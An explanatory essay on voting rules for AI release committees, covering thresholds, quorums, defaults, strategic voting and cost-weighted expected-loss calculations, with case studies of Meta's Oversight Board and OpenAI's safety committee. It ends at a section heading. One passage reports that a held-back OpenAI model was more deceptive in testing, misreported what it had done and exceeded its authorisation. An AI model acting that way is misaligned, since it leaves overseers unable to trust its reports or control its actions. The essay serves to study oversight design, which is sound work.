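# Voting rules for AI oversight committees: thresholds, vetoes, lotteries and strategic voting

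## What an oversight committee decides and what a voting rule does

An oversight committee is any body whose vote approves, restricts, delays or stops the development or release of an AI system, or advises on it. A voting rule is the procedure that turns the members' votes into the committee's decision. Research on such rules goes back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his theorem on how often a majority gets a factual question right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces a family of results back to that theorem. Researchers have hardly tested voting rules on AI committees, so most of the evidence comes from theory, laboratory experiments and expert panels in other fields.

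In the basic vote, a committee chooses whether to release a model or hold it (keep it back for now). A wrongful release lets out an unsafe model, and a wrongful hold keeps back a safe one. OpenAI faced this kind of choice in September 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company also has a four-member safety committee, which can request that a release wait until certain safeguards are in place. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release (Fortune, 2025).

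Suppose seven people meet to decide whether a company may release a new model. They have all read the test results. Four think the model is safe enough and three do not. Whether the company may release it depends on a procedure written long before the meeting.

### The parts of the procedure

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, expect virtually all such boards to decide by voting, and they list what a charter must then settle, including who may vote. That could be every member, only a subcommittee, or outside experts given a temporary vote on a matter they know well. Members with a conflict of interest have to abstain, which matters a good deal if some of the seven work for the developer. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for its decision but makes a more basic objection, that a private company should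 not be the one to decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Changing the voting threshold inside the company would not meet that objection.

Somebody must also call the meeting and word the question. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board cannot respond properly to an emergency if it can meet only when the company asks it to. The wording matters just as much. Suppose a member reads the tests and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the model is safe. She votes yes if asked "Is the model safe?" but may well vote no if asked "Should we release it?", even though she has the same evidence and answers honestly both times. If a wrongful release would be 20 times as bad as a wrongful hold, the expected harm is 0.3 × 20 = 6 from releasing and 0.7 from holding. Someone must therefore settle which question the committee is answering before anyone can say what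 a correct answer would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar ambiguity in presidential elections, where it is unclear whether voters should say who best promotes the public good or who best satisfies the citizens' preferences.

Release and hold are rarely the only options on the ballot. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes how OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra, the model before the one it held back. OpenAI first slowed the release to add safety measures, then limited access to the strongest hacking tools. A committee that can choose a limited release may never have to answer a plain yes-or-no question, but with three options, there may be no majority for any of them.

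The approval threshold is the number of votes required to approve a release. On a seven-member committee, a simple majority is four votes, but a charter may require five, six or all seven. The charter must also specify whether the threshold is a fraction of the members present or of the whole committee. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a ten-member board with seven members present, where a majority of those present is four votes and a majority of the whole board is six. If the threshold is based on the whole board, being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting against the motion.

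A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for the vote to count. It can give a minority a veto. Suppose the seven-member committee has a threshold of four and a quorum of six. Two members who expect to lose can stay away, and the other five cannot decide anything, even if they all agree.

What happens then depends on the default, which is the outcome if no motion passes. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a majority or quorum could bias a board "towards inaction". For an AI release, inaction means holding the model if the company needs the committee's approval, but releasing it if the company may go ahead unless the committee objects. In the example of the four who favour release and the three who do not, suppose any motion needs five votes to pass. If the default is to hold, a motion to release fails by one vote and the model is held; if the default is to release,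 a motion to hold fails by two and the model is released. A high threshold is therefore cautious only if the default is to hold. The power to "request delays" that Kolter described seems, on its face, to fit an arrangement in which a launch proceeds unless the committee steps in.

### Different evidence or different aims

The three dissenters in the invented case may share the other four members' goals but interpret the tests differently. For example, one member may have seen the model help with a cyberattack, while another has seen it refuse the same request fifty times. Or the members may agree about what the tests show but have different interests. A developer wants revenue, a government may worry about security or about falling behind another country, a competitor would welcome a delay to the launch, and members of the public may suffer harms that none of the others do.

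The first kind of disagreement has a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet. Each vote is evidence about that answer, and counting the votes pools what the members know. Jury theorems describe this case, and their central assumption is that one option is correct regardless of who votes or how. Discussion usually helps too, because members who share their sources have more evidence to judge from, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that groups sometimes share misleading evidence or follow a bad opinion leader.

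When members' interests conflict, a count of votes measures only how many seats each side has. More discussion may clear up misunderstandings, but it gives the developer no reason to stop wanting revenue. A voting rule then needs to divide influence fairly or protect those who would be hurt, and a rule that does this can be bad at pooling evidence. A veto, for example, protects a member whose interests the others would override, but it also lets one member who misreads a test block a safe model.

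When some people vote by interest and others for the common good, the result can be worse than if everyone did one or the other. The winning option may be neither in most voters' interest nor what most of them think right. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells a numerical example by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Option A is in the interest of 40 per cent of voters and option B in the interest of the other 60 per cent. In each group, 80 per cent believe that B serves the common good and the rest believe that A does. B would win 60 to 40 if everyone voted by interest, and 80 to 20 if everyone voted for the common good. But if the first group votes by interest and the second for the common good, A gets all of the first group's votes and a fifth of the second's, and wins with 52 per cent.

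The example is contrived and, according to the retelling, may be unlikely. It seems more plausible on a committee where company representatives vote with their employer and independent members vote based on the test results.

### Costlier mistakes and bigger stakes

People who call the stakes of AI release "asymmetric" may mean that one mistake is worse than the other, or that some committee members, or the people they represent, stand to gain or lose more from the decision than others do. The cost ratio is how many times worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful hold, and it can be high even if each mistake would harm all members equally. Stakes can also be unequal among members even if the two mistakes are equally bad overall, for instance if a delay would bankrupt one firm and barely affect anyone else. A high cost ratio is a reason to require more votes for release, whereas unequal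 stakes are a more contested reason to give some members more say.

Committee members can agree on how likely a model is to be safe and still disagree about releasing it, because they bear different losses from a mistake. Suppose that withholding a safe model causes a loss of 1, all borne by the developer, and that releasing an unsafe one causes a loss of 20, of which the developer bears 2 and the public the rest. Release is worth the risk when the chance that the model is safe exceeds *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the loss from a wrongful release divided by the loss from a wrongful hold. For society as a whole, *r* is 20 and the threshold is about 95 per cent. For the developer, *r* is 2 and the threshold is about 67 per cent. If everyone agrees that the chance is 80 per cent, the developer votes for release and a representative of the public votes to hold. Further testing will not resolve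 the disagreement unless it changes that estimate.

A mistake is more serious if it can't be undone. A committee can lift a hold next month, but what it can do about a release depends on the form of the release. If customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the company's servers, and the company can check who its customers are and restrict access if necessary, as Schuett and colleagues note. That limits further harm but doesn't undo harm already done. If the company publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone who downloads them has a working copy that the company can't take back.

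So a committee may need two cost ratios for the same model, a lower one for a vote on API access and a higher one for a vote on publishing the weights. Reversible decisions also let a company learn as it goes. In a staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, the company puts out a smaller model first and a larger one only if it sees no meaningful misuse, though this approach has critics. A hold is reversible only if someone has the right to call another vote, and even then users have lost months of access.

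### Honest and strategic votes

A member votes honestly when her vote matches her own evidence or true preference, as when she votes for release because her tests suggest that the model is safe. She votes strategically when she departs from that evidence or preference because she expects a better result. For example, a member who wants a full release but sees that it cannot win may vote for a limited release to prevent a hold.

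A member is pivotal if her vote changes the outcome, given how the others voted. With seven members and a threshold of four, she is pivotal when the other six split three to three. A rule is strategyproof if no member can gain by misreporting a preference. A majority vote between release and hold is strategyproof, since a member who wants release cannot make it more likely by voting to hold.

The definition refers only to preferences, but members who all want to release the model if and only if it is safe may still have reason to vote against their own evidence, even under majority rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this epistemic-strategic voting. It arises because a member's vote matters only when it is pivotal, which under majority rule means that the others have split evenly, and that split is itself information about the model. Strategic voting therefore does not prove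 bad faith or a hidden interest.

### Seven members in numbers

To compare rules numerically, we assume that the model the invented committee reviews is as likely to be safe as unsafe before anyone looks at the evidence. Each of the seven members then forms a view that is right with probability 0.7, whether the model is safe or not, and the members err independently. An honest member votes for release if her evidence points to safety, and leaves the voting rule to account for the costs. The cost ratio is 20.

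The yardstick is expected loss. A wrongful hold counts as 1, a wrongful release as 20 and a correct decision as 0, so that

expected loss = 0.5 × P(hold, if safe) × 1 + 0.5 × P(release, if unsafe) × 20.

A committee that never releases anything makes no wrongful releases but holds back every safe model, which gives a loss of 0.5. Any rule with a higher loss is worse than holding no vote and releasing nothing. The table compares this benchmark with a few simple arrangements, with honest votes unless otherwise noted.

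| Arrangement | Chance of holding a safe model | Chance of releasing an unsafe one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Always release | 0% | 100% | 10.00 |
| One member decides alone | 30% | 30% | 3.15 |
| Four votes of seven | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.32 |
| Four votes of seven, three members always vote for release | 0.8% | 76.0% | 7.60 |

The simple majority is right 87.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for never releasing, but its expected loss is more than twice as high because half of its mistakes release an unsafe model, and each of those counts as a loss of 20. The majority does better than never releasing when the loss from releasing an unsafe model is less than about 6.9 times the loss from withholding a safe one. It also does better at a ratio of 20 if nine in ten of the models that reach the committee are safe, with an expected loss of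 0.37 against 0.90. These figures don't show how much a higher threshold would help, which needs a separate calculation.

Some of the assumptions make the committee look better than it is. The most doubtful is that members err independently. Members who vote in secret without conferring can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such common causes as the normal case. If all seven trusted one faulty evaluation, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the loss would rise to 3.15, the same as for a single member. A real committee's loss presumably falls between that figure and the loss with independent members. It is also doubtful that members are equally accurate whether or not there is a flaw. Very specific truths are harder to recognise than their opposites, so members looking for one particular hidden flaw may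 be right less often when it is there.

In the last row of the table, the members no longer share an aim. Three vote for release whatever the tests show, while the four independent members follow their evidence and are as competent as before. Release still takes four votes, so the committee approves an unsafe model if at least one of those four is mistaken, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent.

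## The voting rules of existing AI oversight bodies

In the seven-member example, everyone knows that all seven members vote, that four votes release the model, and that the model is not released if the motion fails. Few real bodies publish such a complete rule. As of early October 2026, Meta's Oversight Board comes closest, but it rules on posts rather than models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, so it is more like the committee in the example, but the public agreements about it contain no voting threshold, and OpenAI has not published the documents that define its powers.

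### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) require a majority of all members for a quorum and a majority of those present to decide ordinary business. Without a quorum, the meeting adjourns. Each member has one vote and may abstain, but cannot vote by proxy.

Together, these two majorities allow a small group to decide. Schuett and colleagues counted 22 board members in 2023. A quorum would then be 12 members, and 7 of those 12 are a majority, so less than a third of the board can carry a motion. On the seven-member committee, the same rule would let three members release a model if only four attended. Because the majority depends on how many members are present, a member who attends and abstains also makes a motion harder to pass, while an absent member does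 not, as long as the others still make a quorum.

Content cases follow a stricter procedure. A panel of five hears each standard case. Members are assigned at random where availability allows, and at least one comes from the region the content mainly affects. All five must take part, and none may abstain. If one cannot attend, the board reschedules the deliberation or finds a replacement. The panel seeks consensus, and if it finds none, three votes decide the case. Five votes on a yes-or-no question cannot tie, so the panel needs no tie-breaking rule.

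The rest of the board then reads the panel's draft. If a majority objects, a new panel hears the case again, so the full board can reopen a decision but does not rewrite it. Under the bylaws, urgent cases skip this second vote, and the panel decides alone within 30 days. The target for a standard case is 90 days.

Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024), the committee that selects cases tries to reach consensus but needs only a simple majority, and a majority of the full board can overrule it. Meta can refer a case but cannot make the board take it. Meta can also make interim decisions about urgent content while the board deliberates, although it has agreed to accept the final ruling. Meta's decisions therefore stand unless the board takes the case and overturns them. That may be tolerable for a post, which Meta can take down or restore later. But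 an AI developer with the same right could publish a model's weights before the committee voted, and a ruling against the release could not undo it.

Meta has committed to carrying out the board's rulings on content unless doing so would break the law. It can declare a case ineligible if, for example, a decision to leave a post up could expose Meta or the board's members to criminal liability. The board may be fairly independent in other respects, since a member can be removed only for breaching the code of conduct, and only if two-thirds of the other members vote for it and the board's managers and trustees agree. Co-chairs have less protection in that role, because the managers can remove them from it without a board vote. Schuett and colleagues recommend similar rules for removing members of any AI ethics board: a special majority, a special reason, and no removals over the substance of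 a decision.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Before OpenAI releases a model, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document for regulators in May 2026.

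On that description, the committee oversees decisions that other people make. It has stronger powers under the agreements that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee within the nonprofit and lets it require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models" even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow release. The Delaware terms, as set out by Delaware News (2025), give it the same power.

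The memorandum has no voting threshold, quorum or provision for a tie for the committee. Some of these rules may be in two documents that are not public: a written consent of September 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority, and a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, has called on OpenAI to release the consent and disclose the relevant language of the contract. It points out that outsiders do not know which decisions OpenAI counts as matters of "safety and security".

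The missing rule matters because the public terms are compatible with either default. A right to approve releases implies that a release is held by default, while a power to halt them implies that it goes ahead. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, which announced the committee's independent status, gave the committee authority to delay a release "along with the full board". This wording leaves open whether the committee could act alone at the time, though the 2025 memorandum assigns the power to the committee itself.

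The committee had four members when OpenAI made it independent, so it could split two against two. If its members were as accurate as those in the seven-member example, voted honestly, and needed three votes to pass any motion, they would tie about 26 per cent of the time. The expected loss is 1.01 if a tie holds back the model and 3.52 if a tie releases it. For a committee of this size, the unpublished default for ties might therefore matter more than any other part of the rule.

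There is a little evidence about how the committee works in practice. According to Not For Private Gain, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. He said it had also asked many times for information or more data before its final review, which had delayed the model too. A routine final review before launch suggests a right to approve releases more than the phrase "request delays" does. The testimony also suggests that the committee can delay a model without a vote, by asking a question. In the testimony the campaign quotes, Kolter did not say whether a question from one member is enough, which would give each member a small temporary veto.

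The nonprofit's board, which gave the committee its authority, is best placed to override it. The memorandum requires the nonprofit to notify California's attorney general before materially changing that authority, but not to get consent. The nonprofit also appoints and can remove the company's directors, which formally puts it above the company, but almost the same people sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain found in September that Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, although OpenAI had promised to have at least one more such director by late October.

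Members of the committee other than Kolter are thus likely to be directors of the company whose model they would be stopping. The company's charter legally requires them to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, when they decide about safety, and there is no public evidence that anyone has broken this duty. But these directors would hold three of the four seats, and if they let the company's interests sway them, the results would be closer to those in the last row of the earlier table, where three of seven members always vote for release.

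### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026, is the obvious test of these arrangements. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* carried a report that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal testing, including cases where it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Explaining the decision to the press, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

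Neither Jain's published remarks nor the coverage by CBS News and The Business Times mentions a committee or a vote. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", by which he means that OpenAI acted without a government, and he does not discuss who decided inside the company. The leadership may have acted on a recommendation, the committee may have demanded a halt, or the safety staff may have persuaded everyone before the question reached either group.

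The reasons Jain gave do fit the committee's special power. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and a model can stay below them while exceeding its instructions and misreporting its work. The committee could then halt a release that the thresholds might permit. But this shows only that the committee could have acted. If the leadership decided first, the committee's voting rule made no difference, and the episode is not evidence for or against the rule.

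### Bodies that choose directors or give advice

Some oversight bodies affect releases without voting on them. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors, and Anthropic designed that share to grow to a majority. The directors and managers run the company. If the trustees dislike how it releases its models, they can replace directors, but this is a slow way to influence an imminent release.

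When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The announcement did not give the percentage, which determines how many votes are needed to block a change. If it were 75 per cent, holders of slightly more than a quarter of the votes could block one, and if it were 90 per cent, slightly more than a tenth could.

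The European Union's AI Act of 2024 created an AI Board with one representative from each member state. The representatives adopt the board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, or 18 of 27. The board advises the European Commission and the member states but has no vote on whether a company may release a model. Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission then decides whether to investigate and can eventually require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

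Models are released by default here, because a developer must meet legal duties but does not need the panel's permission. An unjustified alert takes up some staff time and causes the developer some annoyance, whereas a missed one might leave a dangerous model on the market. That is a reason to let a few experts raise an alert, even if one thinks withdrawing a model should require broad agreement.

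| Body | Who votes | Votes needed | If no motion passes | Is the vote binding? | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, content panel | Five members | Three, if no consensus | Meta's decision stands | Yes, with legal exceptions | A majority of the full board can order a new panel |
| Oversight Board, other business | All members | Majority of those present | No change | Depends on the matter | The managers, on some appointments and removals |
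| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Four members at its creation | Not published | Unclear from public terms | Yes, under its agreed powers | The nonprofit's board can change its authority |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, on directors only | No figure in the 2023 announcement | No vote on releases | Yes, for its board seats | A supermajority of stockholders |
| EU AI Board | One representative per member state | Two-thirds for its rules of procedure | The developer may still release | No, it gives advice | The Commission need not follow it |

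### Votes that did not hold

Schuett and colleagues treat whether a board's decisions are binding as a separate design choice from its voting rule. A contract can bind a company to the decisions of an outside board, as it does with Meta's, although the worst legal consequence of a breach is having to pay compensation. They think it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make the decisions of a board of employees binding. They found only one AI ethics board, Meta's, that could make binding decisions in 2023.

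A contract can also allow an override but make it hard to use. One of their suggestions is to let the company's directors overrule the ethics board by a majority at least as large as the board's own. If the seven-member committee votes five to two (71 per cent) to hold a model, a board of nine directors would need seven votes to release it, since six would be only 67 per cent. I expect such a rule to encourage committee members to seek a larger majority than they need, because each extra vote makes the decision harder to reverse.

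Boards without legal force have to rely on pressure. They can publish their advice or resign, and Schuett and colleagues add that employees can threaten to leave if the company ignores the board. Resignation has little effect if the company is willing to accept the embarrassment. When Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon announced a new board later that year.

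OpenAI's board found out in November 2023 that even full legal authority may not be enough. It had six directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four voted to remove Altman, a majority that would also have met a two-thirds threshold. The board controlled the nonprofit, which controlled the company, so nobody had a formal right to overrule the decision.

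More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the removal at most four days earlier. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion.

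Earlier the same year, Schuett and colleagues had listed the threat of staff departures among the things that could make a company follow its board. At OpenAI, staff used that threat to reverse the board's decision. A higher voting threshold might have prevented the chief executive's removal, but it would not obviously have helped otherwise. This is only one case, and it concerned a popular chief executive, so it may be a poor guide to how staff would react to a delayed model. But a committee that delays a model also faces people who can take their money or labour elsewhere. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

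### What inaction means under each default

Most of the other choices on Schuett and colleagues' list seem procedural. A charter has to specify whether members vote on paper, by a show of hands or electronically, whether they may send a proxy, how much notice they get, and who sees the minutes. It may also let a motion pass with less than half the votes if it gets more than any alternative. Schuett and colleagues regard one vote per member as common sense for most boards, though they mention schemes that let members express how strongly they feel, and some international organisations weight votes.

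The notice period for meetings can decide whether a release goes ahead. The Oversight Board's members get at least eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person and, except in an imminent emergency, two days' notice of a remote one. If a company may launch unless its committee objects, and it tells the committee on the morning of the launch, a committee that needs two days' notice can't meet in time to object. If the company has to wait for approval, the notice period only delays the launch slightly.

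Schuett and colleagues warn of a bias towards inaction, which is a bias towards whatever the default is. The table below illustrates its size using the seven-member example. Members vote on a motion to release when the default is to hold, and on a motion to hold when the default is to release. They vote honestly, and any absences are unrelated to their views of the model.

| Votes needed and attendance | Default | Chance of holding a safe model | Chance of releasing an unsafe one | Expected loss |
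|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four votes, all seven present | Either | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.32 |
| Five votes, all seven present | Hold | 35.3% | 2.9% | 0.46 |
| Five votes, all seven present | Release | 2.9% | 35.3% | 3.54 |
| Four votes, five present | Hold | 47.2% | 3.1% | 0.54 |
| Four votes, five present | Release | 3.1% | 47.2% | 4.73 |
| Majority of the five present | Either | 16.3% | 16.3% | 1.71 |

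With all seven members present and four votes needed, the default makes no difference because one side always has four. Raising the requirement to five votes reduces the expected loss by almost two-thirds if the default is to hold, but makes it more than two and a half times as large if the default is to release.

Absences have a similar effect if the charter sets the threshold by the full committee of seven, including absent members. When two members are missing, four of the remaining five have to agree before anything passes. Under a hold default, the committee holds back nearly half of all safe models, and its loss of 0.54 is slightly worse than the 0.50 from never releasing anything. Under a release default, it lets through nearly half of the unsafe ones. Counting only the members present avoids both problems, but five members make more mistakes than all seven would.

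The example treats a wrongful approval as worse than a wrongful hold, which favours a hold default. If the two errors were about equally bad, the two defaults would do about equally well. The example also leaves out the harm from delay beyond a single wrongful hold. A committee that rarely reaches a decision might lose the company's cooperation, and a company that sees no chance of approval has a reason to classify its next model as a minor update that needs no vote.

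Members can also exploit the default by staying away to break the quorum. If the quorum is six of the seven members, any two can do this. The tactic helps opponents of release if the default is to hold the model, and supporters if the default is to release it. Those supporters can then get the model released without defending their view or casting a vote. The Oversight Board's content panels avoid this problem by replacing any member who cannot attend. A release committee could do the same if it had qualified substitutes.

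A deadline can change the default from blocking a release to allowing it. Suppose the company needs the committee's approval to release a model but may go ahead if the committee has not decided within 30 days. Two members who want the launch can then prevent a decision by missing meetings until the deadline passes.

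## How many votes approval should need when one mistake costs more

A threshold of five votes with a hold default gives the seven-member committee an expected loss of 0.46, the lowest of the arrangements compared so far. A threshold of six reduces the loss slightly more, and a threshold of seven raises it again. These figures assume that all seven members attend and vote honestly, but a high threshold can give members a reason to vote against their evidence.

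### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that voters err independently and all have the same chance, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100 per cent. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three voters, 87 per cent with seven and 95 per cent with fifteen. In a very large group, the share of correct votes is almost always close to 70 per cent, which is well over half.

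But the theorem treats all mistakes as equally bad. At a cost ratio of 20, a fifteen-member committee that decides by simple majority still has an expected loss of 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 from never releasing anything. Adding eight competent, independent members therefore helps less than requiring one more vote from the original seven.

### From votes to odds

Release is worth the risk, as explained earlier, when the chance that the model is safe exceeds *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the cost ratio. If *p* is that chance once the votes are in, the condition is the same as

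*p*/(1 − *p*) > *r*,

or in words, the odds that the model is safe must exceed the cost ratio.

Bayes' theorem gives those odds. A member with accuracy *q* votes for release with probability *q* if the model is safe and 1 − *q* if it is unsafe. Her vote for release therefore multiplies the odds of safety by *q*/(1 − *q*), and her vote to hold divides them by the same number. One vote each way cancels out, so only the lead matters, meaning the votes for release minus the votes to hold:

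odds after the vote = prior odds × [*q*/(1 − *q*)]ᵐ, where *m* is the lead.

In the seven-member example, *q* is 0.7 and each net vote multiplies the odds by 7/3, or about 2.33. A four-to-three vote is a lead of one, a five-to-two vote is a lead of three, and so on. The table shows the odds after each result and how a rule requiring at least that many votes performs.

| Votes for release | Odds that the model is safe | Chance of holding a safe model | Chance of releasing an unsafe one | Expected loss |
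|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 2.3 to 1 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.32 |
| 5 of 7 | 12.7 to 1 | 35.3% | 2.9% | 0.46 |
| 6 of 7 | 69 to 1 | 67.1% | 0.4% | 0.37 |
| 7 of 7 | 377 to 1 | 91.8% | 0.02% | 0.46 |
| Never release | – | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

The odds that the model is safe pass 20 to 1 between five votes and six, so six is the best threshold. After a vote of five to two, the model is about 93 per cent likely to be safe, but a cost ratio of 20 requires slightly more than 95 per cent.

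A six-vote threshold is so strict that the committee holds back two-thirds of safe models. Thresholds of five and seven have almost the same expected loss, but most of the loss at five comes from releasing unsafe models, while nearly all of the loss at seven comes from holding back safe ones. The developer and the public bear different losses, so they may rank these two thresholds differently.

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, derived the best threshold for a committee of any size *n* whose members are equally accurate. In the terms used here, the share of votes for release must be at least

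½ × [1 + (ln *r* − ln prior odds) / (*n* × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)))].

For the seven members this comes to 75 per cent, or 5.3 votes, which means six in practice.

### When even a unanimous vote is not enough

If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, a vote of six to one no longer justifies release, because the odds that the model is safe are only 69 to 1. A unanimous vote does, but a committee that required one would approve only about one safe model in twelve. Its expected loss would be 0.47, only slightly lower than if it never released anything.

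At a cost ratio of 1,000, even a unanimous vote of these seven members cannot justify a release, because the resulting odds of 377 to 1 fall short of the 1,000 to 1 needed. A committee that released on a unanimous vote would have an expected loss of 0.57. More generally, Nitzan and Paroush state that a decision-maker should choose an option without consulting anyone when the prior odds and the payoffs favour it so strongly that all the advisers together could not outweigh them. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, gives an example from criminal trials. If jurors are right 60 per cent of the time, the probability of guilt before any evidence is heard is one in a thousand, and a conviction requires 99 per cent certainty, then "guilty" needs a lead of 29 votes, so a jury of twelve could never convict.

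A stricter voting rule can't help a committee in this position, because no rule is stricter than unanimity. The committee could expand to nine members and require all nine to agree. That would give odds of about 2,050 to 1, which is enough to justify release, but the committee would approve only 4 per cent of safe models. Better evidence would help far more. If the original seven members were right 80 per cent of the time instead of 70, six votes would give odds of 1,024 to 1, just enough to justify release, and the committee would approve 58 per cent of safe models.

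Members have to work for that extra accuracy, and they may not want to. *Appointed learning for the common good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022) models a committee in which each member decides how much effort to put into gathering information before voting. She does all of her own work, but everyone shares the benefit and her vote is unlikely to decide the outcome, so she does too little. The paper proposes a small committee of at least three members, with payments that depend on the winning side's lead. An AI committee would probably do better to pay members for the hours they spend running their own tests, because a bonus for large leads could tempt them to agree with one another. The model avoids that problem by assuming that members always vote as their information suggests.

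### A fixed lead or a fixed proportion

Most charters express a special majority as a proportion, such as two-thirds. List argues that this is the wrong measure for getting a factual question right. He compares a jury of 12 that votes 12 to 0 with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493. If all the jurors are equally accurate and independent, the second result is stronger evidence because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12.

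Whether the rule sets a proportion or a lead can matter a lot, even on a committee of plausible size. Suppose the seven-member committee writes its rule as "six-sevenths of the members" and later grows to 21. Release then needs 18 votes, the committee approves only 9 per cent of safe models, and its expected loss is 0.46, higher than when it had seven members. If the rule had instead required a lead of five votes, the same as six to one, release would need 13 votes, the committee would approve 85 per cent of safe models, and the expected loss would be 0.10. List shows that when the required proportion is higher than the members' accuracy, the chance that the committee approves a safe model falls towards zero as the committee grows.

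A rule based on the lead also works better when members are absent. With a cost ratio of 20 and an accuracy of 0.7, release needs a lead of at least four. That means six votes for release if seven members attend, five if six attend, and all five if five attend.

This argument, however, assumes that each member is as good at recognising unsafe models as safe ones. Suppose instead that each member votes correctly 80 per cent of the time if the model is safe but only 60 per cent of the time if it is unsafe. A vote for release then doubles the odds of safety, whereas a vote to hold divides them by three. Six of seven is still the best threshold, but only just, with odds of 21 to 1 after a vote of six to one. That threshold now lets through 1.9 per cent of unsafe models, five times as many as before.

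On the 21-member committee, a vote of 13 to 8 would now be almost worthless as evidence that the model is safe, with odds of about 1.25 to 1, and release should require 15 votes. List proves more generally that if members recognise safe models more reliably than unsafe ones, a fixed lead becomes weaker evidence as the committee grows. In that case, no fixed lead or fixed proportion works for every committee size. A charter could instead list the number of votes required for each number of members present.

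### Members who differ in accuracy

If some members are more accurate than others, their votes should count for more. Nitzan and Paroush show that the best weight for each member's vote is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is that member's own accuracy, so a member who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The committee adds the weights of the members who favour release, subtracts the weights of those who don't, and releases the model if the result exceeds ln *r* − ln(prior odds).

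The two economists had already studied members with a shared aim but different abilities in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). They showed that a weighted majority is best if the two options are equally likely to be correct and the two mistakes are equally harmful. The 1984 paper also covers cases where one mistake is more harmful or one option is more likely to be correct from the start. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan generalised several of these earlier results in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997).

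Suppose one of the seven members is a specialist who is right 90 per cent of the time, while the other six are right 70 per cent of the time. Her vote has a weight of 2.20 and each of theirs has 0.85, so hers counts for about 2.6 times as much. At a cost ratio of 20, the weights in favour of release must exceed the weights against by more than 3.00. If she favours release, four of the other six must agree with her. If she opposes it, she has a veto even if the charter doesn't give her one, because six votes against hers would bring the odds in favour of release to only 18 to 1, short of the required 20 to 1.

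This rule has an expected loss of 0.24. With equal votes, the same seven people would do best with a threshold of five, for an expected loss of 0.31. The improvement is worth having if the committee knows who the specialist is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any proxy for competence may be misleading. A member given a weight of 2.20 because of her reputation could block many safe models if she is no better than the others.

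### When everyone reads the same report

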